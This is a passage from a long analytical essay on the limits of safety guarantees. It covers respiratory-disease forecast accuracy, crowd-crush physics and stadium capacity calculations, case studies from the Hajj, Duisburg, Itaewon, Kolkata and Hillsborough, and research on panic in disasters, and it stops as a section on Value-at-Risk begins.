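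Cases were harder to forecast than deaths, partly because deaths follow cases, so forecasters could use reported cases to predict deaths. In November 2020, case counts fell inside the ensemble's intervals in fewer than half of states and territories, even one week ahead. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set, as Omicron spread, the eventual case counts were outside the 95% interval for most places at every horizon.

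Only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline on state-level cases. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* similarly finds that about two-thirds of case models did worse than assuming no change. It also reports no advantage for ensembles, but it scores only the best guess in each forecast. Lopez and colleagues score the whole predicted range, which matters more for a safety margin.

Forecasts were generally better for larger populations, as Kurtz's theorem would suggest. But national forecasts also missed turning points in cases, and independent random events cannot explain errors that large when there are hundreds of thousands of cases a week. Besides behaviour, the new Omicron variant and continual changes in case reporting contributed to the errors, but only 3 of the 26 case models that Lopez and colleagues studied assumed that people would change their behaviour during the forecast period.

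### Recent respiratory seasons

Forecasters have had fewer surprises since the pandemic, and their intervals have mostly been more reliable. In New Zealand's 2025 season, 95% intervals issued 28 days ahead contained 99.6% of flu data and 98.2% of data on RSV, another respiratory virus, according to *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026). Those intervals were somewhat too wide, which is safer for a hospital than intervals that are too narrow. The COVID-19 forecasts were slow to reflect the rise at the start of the season.

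A model can make good best guesses and still give unreliable prediction intervals. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes a machine-learning model that was among the top performers in the CDC's 2024–25 flu challenge, but its 90% intervals contained only 52.6% of outcomes. A hospital that planned for the top of such an interval would run short far more often than it expected.

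The problem recurred in the US winter of 2025–26. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) gave a likely range of 5,400 to 26,800 admissions for the week ending 27 December. The top of that range is about 8 per 100,000 people. That week was the season's peak, at 13.3 per 100,000, though this rate comes from a different surveillance network, so the comparison is only rough. But in *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 7, 2026* (2026), CDC warned that forecast performance had declined while admissions were rising.

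The forecast for the season as a whole did better. In August 2025 the CDC expected the combined peak for flu, COVID-19 and RSV to be within 20% of the previous winter's. According to the CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, the peak was 16.6 admissions per 100,000, 15% below the previous winter's 19.5. Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus had expected 17.4 in October (*Respiratory Outlook 2025/26 Monthly Update*, 2025). The individual diseases were less predictable than the total. The COVID-19 peak was less than half the previous winter's, and RSV peaked in late February, weeks later than usual.

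One season of good forecasts is little evidence, and forecasters have few seasons to learn from. Shemetov and Weber (2025, *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*) counted only two usable years of hospital data because the pandemic had distorted the earlier ones. The present season is already unusual, with cumulative flu admissions by mid-October 2026 the highest for that point in the year since at least 2010–11 (Becker's Hospital Review, *how flu admissions compare to past seasons*). Researchers have linked the early start to a single mutation.

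### The dispute over the projections of early 2020

In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London calculated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States would die if governments did nothing and nobody changed their behaviour. Far fewer people died in the first wave, and critics called the projections a failure. Vikram Patel of Harvard wrote that "mountains of dead bodies" in the models had fuelled panic, and that none of the early modellers acknowledged how much they had assumed. *The system-wide effects of dispatch, response and operational performance* quotes the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and colleagues, who blamed poor data, wrong assumptions, group-think and selective reporting, among other faults.

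*MATHEMATICAL MODELS FOR COVID-19 PANDEMIC* replies to Patel that the largest figures came from scenarios without intervention, and that this was explicit in good models. A dire prediction can also lead people to change their behaviour, which makes the prediction wrong.

The defenders of the Imperial figures are right that the outcome did not refute them. The figures assumed that nobody would respond to the epidemic, which the team itself called unlikely. People did respond, so the outcome cannot confirm the figures either. A hospital manager in April 2020 needed to know how many patients would come, not how many would have come if nobody had reacted.

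Other early projections were ordinary forecasts, and some were badly wrong. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), whose figures influenced US policy, at first assumed that deaths would fall as quickly as they had risen. In early April it projected about 60,000 US deaths by early August, but there were more than 150,000. Unmet conditions do not excuse this error, because the projection was a forecast. By contrast, Imperial's model implied that infections could surge again once governments lifted restrictions, and Weitz and colleagues note that this happened in some places.

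In principle, a forecaster can allow for the effect of publishing a forecast. Suppose that 1,000 people a day would die if nobody reacted, and that publishing a forecast of F deaths a day reduces the number to 1,000/(1 + F/50). If the forecaster publishes 1,000, about 48 people a day die, and the forecast is about 20 times too high. If the forecaster publishes 48, people react less and about 510 a day die. A forecast of 200 comes true, because 1,000/(1 + 4) = 200. To find that number, the forecaster has to know how strongly people react, which nobody could measure in advance. The Forecast Hub asked its teams for predictions that allowed for all possible changes, but Cramer and colleagues found that most teams assumed a particular course of policy and behaviour. Risk models in finance have the same problem when their use changes the markets they measure.

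### What a hospital could promise

The case for a guarantee is strongest over the next week or two. In the first waves of COVID-19, it typically took ten days or more from infection to hospital admission, so most of the following week's patients had already caught the virus, and nothing people did could change how many there were. For flu the delay is shorter, often less than a week. Forecasters also don't know how many people are already infected, which is why one-week COVID-19 forecasts could still fail in November 2020.

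England's health service uses forecasts to manage beds and staff. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* (Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 90% intervals for the next 14 days contained close to 90% of outcomes overall. That share dropped in mid-November, when flu rose earlier than expected. Flu then peaked during the forecasters' agreed Christmas break, so managers had to use old forecasts in the busiest weeks.

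A hospital could therefore promise that, with a stated probability, admissions over the next 14 days will stay within its capacity. It should base that probability on how often past forecast intervals contained the actual number of admissions during surges, rather than on their nominal level. For example, 95% intervals that contain the actual number only 80% of the time miss it four times as often as they should.

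Over a longer period, the promise needs a rule for when to act. Suppose a region can admit 1,000 patients a day, admissions double no faster than once a week, and infection precedes admission by ten days. If the authorities can stop infections from growing on the day they act, admissions can still rise by a factor of up to 2^(10/7), or about 2.7, so they must act before admissions reach about 370 a day. If admissions could double every four days, they would have to act at about 180.

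This guarantee requires no forecast of the epidemic's course and can last for months. It assumes that the disease's growth rate stays below a limit, which a new variant may exceed, and that people will obey the restrictions. The mobility data from 2020 give reason to doubt the second assumption.

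## Can crowd crushes be prevented by calculation?

Unlike a hospital, which has to take patients as they come, a stadium can shut its gates, so engineers who plan for crowds can set and enforce a limit on numbers. They can calculate that limit from a few widths, rates and times. Crushes still happen, partly because many crowds gather where nobody has done the calculation, and partly because a limit for a whole site may not prevent overcrowding on one ramp or staircase.

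### How people die in a crush

Most people who die in a crowd crush suffocate. The chest has to expand to draw in air, and pressure from the surrounding bodies can prevent this. *Accidental compression of the thoracic wall* (Voucharas, Vouchara et al., 2024) describes three men who died under heavy objects with little or no injury to the bones and organs of the chest. In a 1993 paper quoted in *Pressure modelling/analysis*, the American engineer John Fruin attributed virtually all crowd deaths to compressive asphyxia rather than trampling.

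In one case Fruin cited, a load of 6,227 newtons killed a person in about 15 seconds. In another, a load of 1,112 newtons, roughly the weight of 113 kilograms, killed a person in four to six minutes. Five people pushing can exert about 3,430 newtons, so even a crowd that isn't violent can produce a lethal force if nobody has room to step away.

Density determines whether people have that room. When they are packed tightly enough to touch on all sides, a push passes from body to body and adds to other pushes. Fruin wrote that at about seven people per square metre, a crowd becomes "almost a fluid mass" and shock waves can carry people three metres or more.

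### Density, speed and flow

The rule for people in a corridor is the same as for traffic on a road, with width added:

flow = density × speed × width

Suppose a corridor holds 2 people per square metre, walking at 0.68 metres per second. Each metre of width then carries 82 people a minute. If the density rises to 6 people per square metre and they can only shuffle at 0.1 metres per second, each metre of width carries 36. An overfull corridor therefore lets fewer people through, and if arrivals continue, the density keeps rising.

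Fruin graded walkways from A to F by the space each person has, and called the grades levels of service. At level A everyone has more than about 3.2 square metres and can walk at any speed. At level F each person has less than about 0.46 square metres, or more than two people per square metre, and walking becomes a shuffle. Level E, just below that density, has a maximum flow of 25 people a minute per foot of width, or 82 per metre.

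British guidance uses the same figure. The Sports Grounds Safety Authority's *Guide to Safety at Sports Grounds (Green Guide)*, now in its sixth edition, explains how to calculate how many people a ground can safely hold. The Authority's *Egress* gives a maximum exit flow of 82 people per metre of width per minute on level ground and 66 on steps, and warns that children, alcohol, weather and the result of the match can affect the rate.

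The figure of 82 may be too high for some crowds. Helbing and Mukerji (2012), in *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures*, use a maximum possible flow of 1.225 people per metre per second, or about 74 a minute. Sources also differ on density. *Static crowd density (general)* gives the Green Guide's limit for standing spectators as 4.7 per square metre, while *The Impact Of Crowd Composition On Egress Performance* (2020) gives 4.0, with 2.0 for concourses. Both note that the limits depend on body size, so planners should adjust them for the expected crowd.

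### The safe capacity of a football terrace

The Sports Grounds Safety Authority's *Worked Example A* (2018) calculates the capacity of an imaginary ground. Its South Terrace has 408 square metres of standing room, two turnstiles, and two exits, each 1.5 metres wide. Catering outlets near the exits create a medium fire risk, so everyone must be able to get out within six minutes in an emergency, compared with eight after a normal match.

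| Limit | Calculation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Standing room | 408 m² × 4.7 per m² | 1,917 |
| Entry in one hour | 2 turnstiles × 660 | 1,320 |
| Normal exit | 3 m × 66 per minute × 8 minutes | 1,584 |
| Emergency exit | 3 m × 66 per minute × 6 minutes | 1,188 |

The lowest figure sets the capacity, so the terrace may admit 1,188 people, although it has room for over 700 more. Using 4.0 people per square metre instead of 4.7 would make no difference here, because the exits are the tighter limit.

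The result depends on every exit staying open. If fire blocked one of them, 1,188 people would need 12 minutes to leave. The guidance lets managers omit one exit from the calculation as a precaution, which would cut the capacity to 594, but in the example they judge this unnecessary. The guidance also requires the emergency figure to include staff, yet in the example all 1,188 places go to spectators. With 20 stewards on the terrace, the limit for spectators should be 1,168.

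### The social force model

The calculation for the terrace treats the flow through an exit as a known constant. To study what happens when people push, the physicist Dirk Helbing and two colleagues published a model in 2000 that treats each person as a particle with a destination. In Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek's *Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic*, a person of mass m and velocity v obeys:

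m dv/dt = m(v₀e − v)/τ + forces from other people + forces from walls

Here v₀ is the speed the person wants, e the direction, and τ the time it takes to adjust, about half a second. The first force between two people represents their wish to keep apart:

A exp((r − d)/B)

Here d is the distance between their centres, and r is that distance when they touch. With the model's values of A = 2,000 newtons and B = 8 centimetres, the force is about 4 newtons at a gap of 50 centimetres and about 570 newtons at 10 centimetres. When people touch, the model adds two physical forces, resistance to compression and friction between bodies sliding past each other. Both increase as people press together.

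The model's best-known result, "faster is slower", comes from friction. In a simulation, 200 people left a room through a door one metre wide. The room emptied sooner as their desired speed rose to about 1.5 metres per second. At higher desired speeds, people pressed together so hard that friction locked them into arches across the doorway, and the room took longer to empty. The effect was weaker at wider exits. The researchers had no suitable data on real emergencies to test the model quantitatively.

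Fifteen years later, *Experimental proof of Faster-is-Slower in multi-particle systems flowing through bottlenecks* (Pastor, Garcimartín and colleagues, 2015) reported tests of the effect with about 95 volunteers and a door 69 centimetres wide. The researchers told the volunteers to leave as fast as possible while avoiding all contact in some trials, allowing light contact in others, and pushing gently in others. As pushing increased, the average time between one person and the next grew modestly, but long blockages became much more common. Sheep entering a barn and glass beads in a vibrating hopper behaved the same way.

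*Two dimensional outflows for cellular automata with shuffle updates* (2015) reports a typical delay of 15 to 20% when people compete for the exit, and notes that nobody has found the effect in ordinary evacuations with little contact. That delay would lengthen the emergency evacuation of the South Terrace from six minutes to about seven.

Other experiments contradict the effect. *Revisiting the paper "Simulating dynamical features of escape panic"* (Haghani and Ronchi, 2023) cites one in which people who left forcefully, but without aggression, got out much faster than people who were calm and patient. It also objects that the model's social forces are nearly impossible to measure and that its assumptions about panic lack support. Neither experiment could safely use the forces of a real crush, so how people move through doors under those forces remains largely untested. The model is useful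 for finding weak points in a building's design, but the evacuation times it predicts are too uncertain to support a guarantee.

### The 2006 Hajj disaster

Evidence about extreme densities comes mostly from recordings of real crowds. During the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, pilgrims throw pebbles at three pillars in the nearby valley of Mina, from ground level or from the Jamarat Bridge. On 12 January 2006, more than 340 people died in a crush at the entrance to the bridge, which was 44 metres wide. Up to three million pilgrims took part in the ritual, about two-thirds of them within seven hours, an average of nearly 290,000 an hour.

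For *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters*, Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen used software to track pilgrims in video of the area in front of the entrance. At first the crowd moved smoothly. At 11:53 the flow fell below 0.8 people per metre per second, and waves of stopping and starting began to travel backwards through the crowd. At 12:19 the crowd began to throw people about in every direction, a motion the researchers call crowd turbulence. About ten minutes later people began to fall, and those behind could not stop.

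Where the local density passed six people per square metre, the local flow dropped to a third or less. Because people kept arriving, this made the crowd even denser. But unlike cars in a jam, the pilgrims never stopped completely, even at ten per square metre, because the crowd moved them whether or not they wanted to move.

The researchers argue that density alone is a poor alarm, because it varies so much from place to place within a crowd. The highest local densities were about twice the average. They propose a quantity they call pressure:

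pressure = density × variance of velocity

Turbulence began when pressure in the crowd passed 0.02 per second squared. At eight people per square metre, that corresponds to velocities varying by only about five centimetres per second. The fall in flow gave more than 30 minutes' warning of the accident, and the rise in pressure gave about ten. Video from the same place in 2005, when no accident occurred, showed lower pressure. These results are encouraging, but they come from one disaster, and the threshold depends on the area over which the software averages its measurements.

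### The new Jamarat Bridge and the 2015 disaster

Saudi authorities changed the site before the next Hajj, less than a year later. They lengthened the pillars into ellipses so that more people could throw at once, and made the streets and the plaza one-way. Cameras counted pilgrims automatically, and a timetable gave each registered group a route and a time. Helbing and colleagues report that the number of pilgrims rose significantly, yet the ritual passed safely. They had advised on the changes, so they were not neutral judges, but nobody disputes that the ritual passed without a disaster.

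The authorities then replaced the bridge with a multi-storey one designed for about 300,000 pilgrims an hour. There had been a series of deadly crushes at the pillars since the 1990s, but no major one occurred there in the years after the new bridge was built. Because several changes came at once, it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the timetable and how much from the extra space.

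On 24 September 2015, a crush occurred where two streams of pilgrims met at a street junction in Mina, on the way to the bridge. Saudi Arabia reported 769 deaths, while the Associated Press counted more than 2,400 from figures announced by individual countries. The Saudi health minister suggested that some pilgrims had ignored the timetable, and some survivors blamed closed roads. The government has not published a full investigation, so it is unclear whether the timetable failed because pilgrims disobeyed it or because officials changed the routes. In either case, building a bridge that can take 300,000 people an hour does not prevent crushes in the narrow streets leading to it.

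### The Love Parade in 2010

On 24 July 2010, 21 people died and more than 500 were injured at the Love Parade, a free music festival in the German city of Duisburg. Helbing and Mukerji estimate that the site held at most about 175,000 people at a time, well below the city's limit of 250,000. The deaths occurred on the main ramp, which visitors reached through a tunnel and used both to enter and to leave.

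The ramp was 26 metres wide, but fences narrowed it to 10.59 metres. The British crowd scientist Keith Still, in a report on the disaster, calculated its safe capacity:

10.59 × 82 × 60 ≈ 52,100 people an hour

For the hour from 17:00, the organisers expected 90,000 people to arrive and 55,000 to leave, a total of 145,000. That would have required a width of 29.5 metres, so anyone who did this calculation beforehand could have seen that the plan needed strict control of arrivals. The organisers commissioned an expert analysis, but it examined emergency evacuation of the site and did not study normal entry and exit in detail.

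Helbing and Mukerji agree that trouble was foreseeable but dispute that the narrow point caused the deaths. Arrivals were 30 to 50% below the forecast, and surveillance video shows no serious queue at the fences before the police intervened. The first queues formed at the top of the ramp, where slow music trucks got in the way of people entering the site. To relieve the pressure there, the police formed lines across both sides of the tunnel and the middle of the ramp. The lines in the tunnel gave way at about 16:14 and 16:21, while the line on the ramp was still holding people back, so the crowd filled the space between the tunnel and the ramp line.

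The ramp covered about 3,380 square metres. If 600 people a minute arrived and none left, the crowd's density would rise from two to six people per square metre in about 23 minutes, and sooner if people could use only part of the ramp. Turbulence appeared at about 16:34, but the police did not order a complete stop to arrivals until about 16:48. Phones and radios worked badly, and there were no working loudspeakers. Still's calculation was enough to reject the plan, but preventing the deaths on the day would also have required someone to notice the rising density and stop arrivals within minutes.

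### Seoul in 2022 and Kolkata in 2026

On the Saturday before Halloween in 2022, 159 people died after a crush in Itaewon, a nightlife district of Seoul, where nobody had sold tickets or counted people. The crush happened in a sloping alley about 3.2 metres wide at its narrowest. By the Green Guide's rate, such an alley can carry about 260 people a minute in one direction, and fewer when people walk both ways. iDigHardware, a website on building safety, cites an estimate by the crowd researcher Mehdi Moussaïd that the density reached 8 to 10 people per square metre. People had begun calling the police about dangerous crowding more than three hours before the crush. Police investigators later blamed the district, the police and the emergency services for failing to prepare for a foreseeable crowd.

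On 17 October 2026, 19 people died in Kolkata at a pandal, a temporary pavilion for the Hindu festival of Durga Puja. Eleven of the dead were women and five were children. Most died of compression asphyxia and punctured lungs, according to the Hindustan Times' *Traumatic asphyxia, punctured lungs killed most people in Kolkata pandal stampede* (2026).

The official findings so far are preliminary. IANS's *Kolkata stampede* (2026) reports that a forensic examination found too little ventilation and cooling for the crowd. A police source told the agency that the crowd inside far exceeded the pavilion's capacity. It was raining, so people inside refused to leave while others rushed in for shelter. Stephen N R's *Kolkata stampede* (2026) reports that police were also looking into misleading announcements and narrow exits. A judicial committee has three months to report, and the state government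 plans to base next year's safety rules on its findings (IANS's *Kolkata Durga Puja stampede*, 2026).

Like the cold in Texas, the rain was a common shock with two effects at once, because more people arrived and fewer left. A planner who had watched the pavilion on dry evenings would have overestimated how quickly it emptied in the rain. Better cooling might have made the crowd less desperate, but it would not have relieved the pressure on people's chests. Counting people at the entrance would have worked in any weather, as long as stewards could hold back those who were getting wet.

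### Oscillations in the San Fermín crowd

Each July about 5,000 people pack a square in the Spanish city of Pamplona for the opening of the San Fermín festival. The density reaches nine people per square metre in places, yet the event has no record of serious injuries. A team led by Denis Bartolo of the École Normale Supérieure in Lyon filmed the crowd in four different years and published the results in *Nature* in 2025.

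*Dense crowds follow their own rules* (Physics Today, 2025) explains that the crowd began to move in rough circles above about four people per square metre. Each circle took about 18 seconds, much longer than any movement a person makes alone, and involved tens to hundreds of people. Clockwise and anticlockwise circles were equally common. No individual could stop the motion, and a group that weighs tens of thousands of kilograms can crush people against a wall. Bartolo suggests that the square's side streets relieve the pressure, and the ramp in Duisburg had no such outlets.

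The cause of the motion is still uncertain. *When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026) reproduces it with a simple model in which people's bodies and legs repeatedly fall out of balance and recover, though the model's circles take about 12 seconds.

The oscillations start small and grow with density, so the researchers propose that organisers watch for them as a warning. Their appearance alone is not enough to justify an alarm, because the San Fermín crowd passes the threshold every year without disaster. The threshold is also below the 4.7 people per square metre that British guidance allows on a terrace, although terraces have barriers that divide the crowd. A useful alarm would have to depend on how large the oscillations are and whether people can get out, and nobody has yet shown what size should trigger it.

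### What an admission limit can guarantee

Crowds are unusually well suited to guarantees because an organiser can limit density directly. The average density on a terrace with 1,188 people cannot exceed the safe limit, whatever they want or believe. The limit also holds if everyone tries to enter at once, so the organiser does not need to know how people's decisions are correlated. For the city's electricity, a proof that covered every case required seven times the normal peak capacity. A turnstile gives similar protection at little cost because it can stop the next person from entering.

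But people refused entry are still outside, and they can be crushed there. When a security alert requires stewards to search everyone, the Sports Grounds Safety Authority expects each entry point to admit about 350 people an hour instead of 660. If all 1,188 spectators for the South Terrace arrived in the last hour before kick-off, nearly 500 would still be outside when the match began. In June 2025, 11 people died in crushes outside a cricket stadium in Bengaluru. The stadium holds about 35,000, but a far larger crowd had come to celebrate a title after social media posts promised free entry.

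The 1989 disaster at Hillsborough stadium in Sheffield, which killed 97 people, involved both arrivals and the routes people took. Seven turnstiles served 10,100 people with standing tickets, who would have needed more than two hours to get in even at today's maximum rate. A dangerous crush developed outside, and the police opened an exit gate to relieve it. Most people who came through the gate followed the tunnel straight ahead into two central pens that were already full, while the pens at the sides still had room.

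If stewards count the people in each pen separately and can close its entrance at a set limit, nobody needs to predict which pen people will choose. Timed tickets can spread out arrivals, but only if people come at their assigned times. A free street festival usually has neither pens nor tickets, so the police have to use a forecast of attendance to decide when to close streets and stations.

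## Do people panic in disasters?

The football terrace passes its test because 1,188 people can get through the exits in six minutes. That calculation assumes everyone starts to leave immediately and nobody fights at the doors. Sociologists who interview survivors have found much more evidence of people leaving too late than of people fighting, though designers have long worried about the fighting.

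### What researchers mean by mass panic

Researchers use "mass panic" to describe people fleeing without weighing the danger, pushing others aside to save themselves, and catching the impulse from those around them. The everyday sense of "panic" is broader and covers almost any fear or confusion. Fear alone does not meet the researchers' definition, and neither does running from a burning room, which is usually sensible.

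Quarantelli (2001) writes in *The Sociology of Panic* that people flee only if they see a chance of escape, so the crew of a sunken submarine does not panic. Panic is most likely when a sudden threat appears in a confined space and the way out is closing. A nightclub fire is therefore a much better test of whether people panic than a flood is.

Survivors often use the word "panic" loosely. In *Panic*, Clarke (2002) describes a 1999 crash in Little Rock, Arkansas, in which an airliner ran off the runway and caught fire, killing 11 of the 145 people aboard. One passenger told investigators that "panic set in", but he then described finding a hole in the fuselage, trying with several other men to widen it, and letting a flight attendant and six to eight other people out before him.

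### Fifty years of disaster research

The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli began studying disaster survivors in the early 1950s and co-founded the Disaster Research Center. He told Clarke that in nearly 700 field studies he could cite only "a very few marginal instances" of anything like panic. Clarke reached the same conclusion, but conceded that nobody had a full statistical survey of disasters. The 700 studies are also weaker evidence than they seem, because floods and tornadoes seldom leave a crowd competing for one door.

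Some famous panics turned out to be smaller than reported when researchers checked them. In 1973 Swedish radio broadcast a fictional news report of a nuclear accident, and newspapers described people fleeing. According to Quarantelli, a survey found that fewer than 10% of listeners had believed the broadcast and fewer than 1% had reacted in any way. It found nobody who had fled.

The American sociologist Norris Johnson studied two disasters where panic seemed much more likely. In December 1979, 11 people died outside a concert by The Who in Cincinnati. About 8,000 people were waiting, and around 25 fell when the doors opened. The AP quoted a witness who said people had climbed over the bodies to get in. Johnson's *Panic at "The Who Concert Stampede"* (1987) analysed interviews with concertgoers and police officers and found no stampede. People competed mainly to escape the crush, and some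 formed a human barrier around those who had fallen. The people pushing from behind could not see what was happening at the front.

Johnson's other case was the 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, which killed 165 people. Clarke says about 1,200 people were in the club's Cabaret Room, which had three exits. When staff told them to leave, most lined up calmly at the two side exits. Once smoke and fire entered the room, some screamed, pushed or jumped over tables, but few attacked or shoved aside the people in front of them. Clarke concludes that more people would have survived if they had felt urgency sooner.

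On 7 July 2005, four suicide bombers attacked three London Underground trains and a bus, killing 52 other people. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* reports that the psychologists John Drury, Chris Cocking and Stephen Reicher collected accounts from 90 survivors and 56 witnesses. Most were commuters among strangers, and some waited more than 15 minutes in the tunnels for the emergency services. They shared water, tied tourniquets and filed out in an orderly way. The researchers attribute this to a sense of common fate, which made strangers feel like members of one group.

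### Leaving too late

Almost everyone below the floors where the aircraft struck the World Trade Center in 2001 survived. Clarke credits this largely to people's calm, but low occupancy also helped. The towers were less than half full that morning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which investigated the collapse, estimated that about 14,000 people might have died if the towers had been full, because the stairs could not have carried everyone in time.

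NIST's investigators interviewed 803 survivors by telephone. In the North Tower, the median wait before starting to leave was about three minutes on the lower floors and about five just below the impact. People collected their belongings, looked for colleagues and tried to find out what had happened. In the South Tower, an announcement at about 9:00 told people that the building was safe and they could return to their offices. Some turned back, and the second aircraft struck three minutes after the announcement.

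Researchers have found similar delays in many emergencies. People ignore fire alarms because most alarms are false, and tend to interpret early signs of danger as something ordinary. A delay of a few minutes can matter more than pushing at the exit. If everyone on the terrace watches a fire for three minutes before moving, the last person gets out after nine minutes instead of six.

### Objections to the finding

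Interviews are seriously limited as evidence because survivors may remember their own behaviour too favourably, and the dead cannot describe how others treated them. But this does not account for the evidence from the Supper Club, where more than 1,000 people got out and could report what they had seen others do. Video provides a separate check. In footage of 40 passengers leaving an underground train after a phone charger exploded, researchers found little antisocial behaviour and more helping.

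A second complaint is that the definition itself makes panic rare. If panic must be irrational, a researcher can nearly always find a reason for what someone did and exclude the case. With a looser definition, such as disorganisation caused by fear, panic is common in crowd disasters. Johnson (1987), in *Panic and the Breakdown of Social Order*, accepts that behaviour can turn aggressive and selfish when social order breaks down. He calls this "unregulated competition" and explains it by how people come to understand their situation.

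I think this objection succeeds against the broad claim that crowds stay orderly, but not against the narrower claim about irrationality. An engineer who sizes a door needs to know how hard people will push, whatever their reasons. Quarantelli himself came to doubt that panic was a useful scientific concept. Aguirre (2025), in *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*, would keep the concept and compare types of panic more rigorously.

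Sudden mass flight does also happen. In Turin in June 2017, a football crowd mistook the sound of pepper spray for gunshots and ran. Three people died and more than a thousand were injured. A false alarm like this is a good test of the panic theory because no real danger justifies the flight.

### False alarms in Britain

*Understanding collective flight responses to (mis)perceived hostile threats in Britain 2010-2019* (Barr, Drury and Choudhury, 2022) uses ten years of news reports to study crowds reacting to a threat that did not exist. It found 126 incidents, with clear evidence of groups running in only 26. Flight injured 19 people, 16 of them in one incident. Fewer than half of the 26 involved pushing, trampling or other competitive behaviour, and such behaviour appeared more often in the written reports than in the videos. News coverage probably misses many quiet incidents, so running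 may be even rarer than in this sample.

The incidents were not independent. Ten of the 26 occurred in 2017, when terrorists attacked London and Manchester several times. An argument involving a customer caused one of them, in a Manchester shopping centre the day after the bombing of the city's arena. If the 26 had fallen at random over the ten years, the chance of any year having ten or more would be about 1 in 850. Journalists may have reported more false alarms when terrorism was in the news, which would exaggerate the cluster.

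On 24 November 2017, the busiest shopping day of the year, two men fought on a crowded platform at Oxford Circus station in London, and some people thought they heard gunshots. Passengers fled into the street, and the running spread in waves as far as Marble Arch, 0.8 miles away. Sixteen people were injured. Police received about 600 reports of gunfire. They found no sign of an attack and ended their response after about an hour and a half.

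*Explaining a collective false alarm* (Barr, Drury and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 39 people who were present at the false alarm. Only four had heard the supposed shots. Twenty first noticed trouble when they saw other people running. Thirty-six knew about the recent attacks. Armed police arrived within minutes, and many people took the officers' weapons and urgency as proof that the threat was real. Several interviewees hesitated and looked for more information before they ran. In all, 20 ran, 14 hid, others walked away, and one ignored the incident.

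The interviews took place more than four years later, and the researchers excluded volunteers who scored high for anxiety or depression, so the sample may leave out some of the most frightened people. The study also gives less support to the idea that emergencies unite strangers. Helping was patchy and occurred mostly where small groups hid together, such as in shop basements. People elsewhere had no shared idea of where the danger was, and some ran towards Oxford Circus.

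This evidence counts against the panic theory's claims that people flee selfishly and without reasoning, but supports something close to its claim that panic is contagious. People did run because others ran. Barr and colleagues reject the word "contagion" because their interviewees inferred a danger from other people's fear instead of just copying it. The distinction matters in practice because accurate information can correct a mistaken inference.

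### How reasonable people end up running together

Suppose a shopper thinks that ignoring a real attack would be 1,000 times as bad as running for nothing. Running is then the better choice whenever the chance of an attack is above about 1 in 1,000. In a city with several recent attacks, a screaming crowd could easily raise the chance above that level. Every shopper who sees the crowd can reason the same way and decide to run, so their actions are strongly correlated even though each is acting rationally.

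Each person who runs is then evidence of danger to those who see them. Someone who sees 50 people running may treat them as 50 independent witnesses, but all of them may be reacting to one bang, like the ten demand forecasters who learned from the same records. So even though panic is rare, people's reactions still lack the independence that Hoeffding's inequality requires.

The same signal can also have different effects in different places. Barr and colleagues found only one false alarm in Northern Ireland, where police recorded 363 hoax bomb alerts in 2010 alone. They suggest that people there may have become used to such alerts, or that newspapers no longer found them worth reporting. A model fitted to data from Belfast could therefore be badly wrong about London. Behaviour in the same city could also change over time, so a model fitted to data from London in 2012 could be wrong by 2017.

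### What evacuation models need to include

Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009) note in *Everyone for themselves?* that the idea of mass panic has influenced crowd models and building design. Aguirre criticises engineers who assume that crowds are irrational or that they "herd", with people simply following one another. But what happened on Oxford Street suggests that modellers should keep some social influence in their models and make it depend on what people know and whom they trust.

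Researchers have observed that people in disasters delay while they look for information, and often refuse to leave without their companions. Mawson (2005) argues that people who flee are often moving towards familiar people and places, even when those are not safe. People also stop to help, which delays them and may save someone else. A simulation with a single panic setting that makes everyone push harder represents this behaviour poorly.

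*Where the Smoke Was Coming From* (Young, 2024) builds some of this into a simulation in which people have companions, staff have duties to customers, and everyone reacts to the smoke and fire around them. An earlier version reproduced most of what people did in the Station nightclub fire in Rhode Island, which killed 100 people in 2003. A match with one fire is limited evidence, so Young used the Beverly Hills fire to test whether the same rules would work in another building.

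Family ties and shared information have very different effects on how a crowd divides between exits. Suppose 1,200 people leave a room by two identical exits. If each person chooses at random, about 600 use each exit, give or take 17. If they come in families of three that stay together, the variation rises only to about 30. But if a mistaken announcement sends everyone to the same exit, they take twice as long to leave as they would if they split evenly.

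### The cost of expecting panic

Officials who expect panic may withhold the information that people need to act in time. Clarke writes that during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators played down the danger, even to government officials, because they wanted to "ease the level of panic and concern". According to a note added in 2005 to *Fear of Fear* (2003), a column on the website of the risk consultant Peter Sandman, officials and experts who knew that a tsunami might be coming in the Indian Ocean in December 2004 gave no warning because they feared panic. The region also had no tsunami warning system, so an earlier warning would not have reached everyone.

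The belief that people panic in disasters is common among professionals. *Police and safety professionals fall for myths about people's behaviour in emergencies* (Jarrett, 2013) describes a survey by Drury and colleagues in which many British planners and responders endorsed some of these myths. Blaming panic can also hide the cause of a disaster. In 2001 about 130 people died at a football stadium in Ghana after police fired tear gas into a crowd of around 30,000 while the exits were locked.

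Warnings also have drawbacks. They may make people more likely to mistake a loud noise for an attack, and they can set many people moving at once, as in the evacuation of Houston. Barr and colleagues still recommend telling the public about threats, because concealment damages trust and because much of the distress on Oxford Street came from not knowing what or where the threat was. People cannot start to leave without a warning, whereas planners can prepare for a rush by staggering departures and keeping exits clear.

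## Why did Value-at-Risk and the Gaussian copula fail in 2008?

Investors often sell because others are selling, just as the shoppers on Oxford Street ran because others were running. Before 2008, banks relied on two models that took little account of this. Value-at-Risk estimated how much a bank could lose when prices moved, and the Gaussian copula estimated how many borrowers would default together. Both reduced the behaviour of a large population to a single number, and both numbers were far too low when American house prices fell.

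### Value-at-Risk

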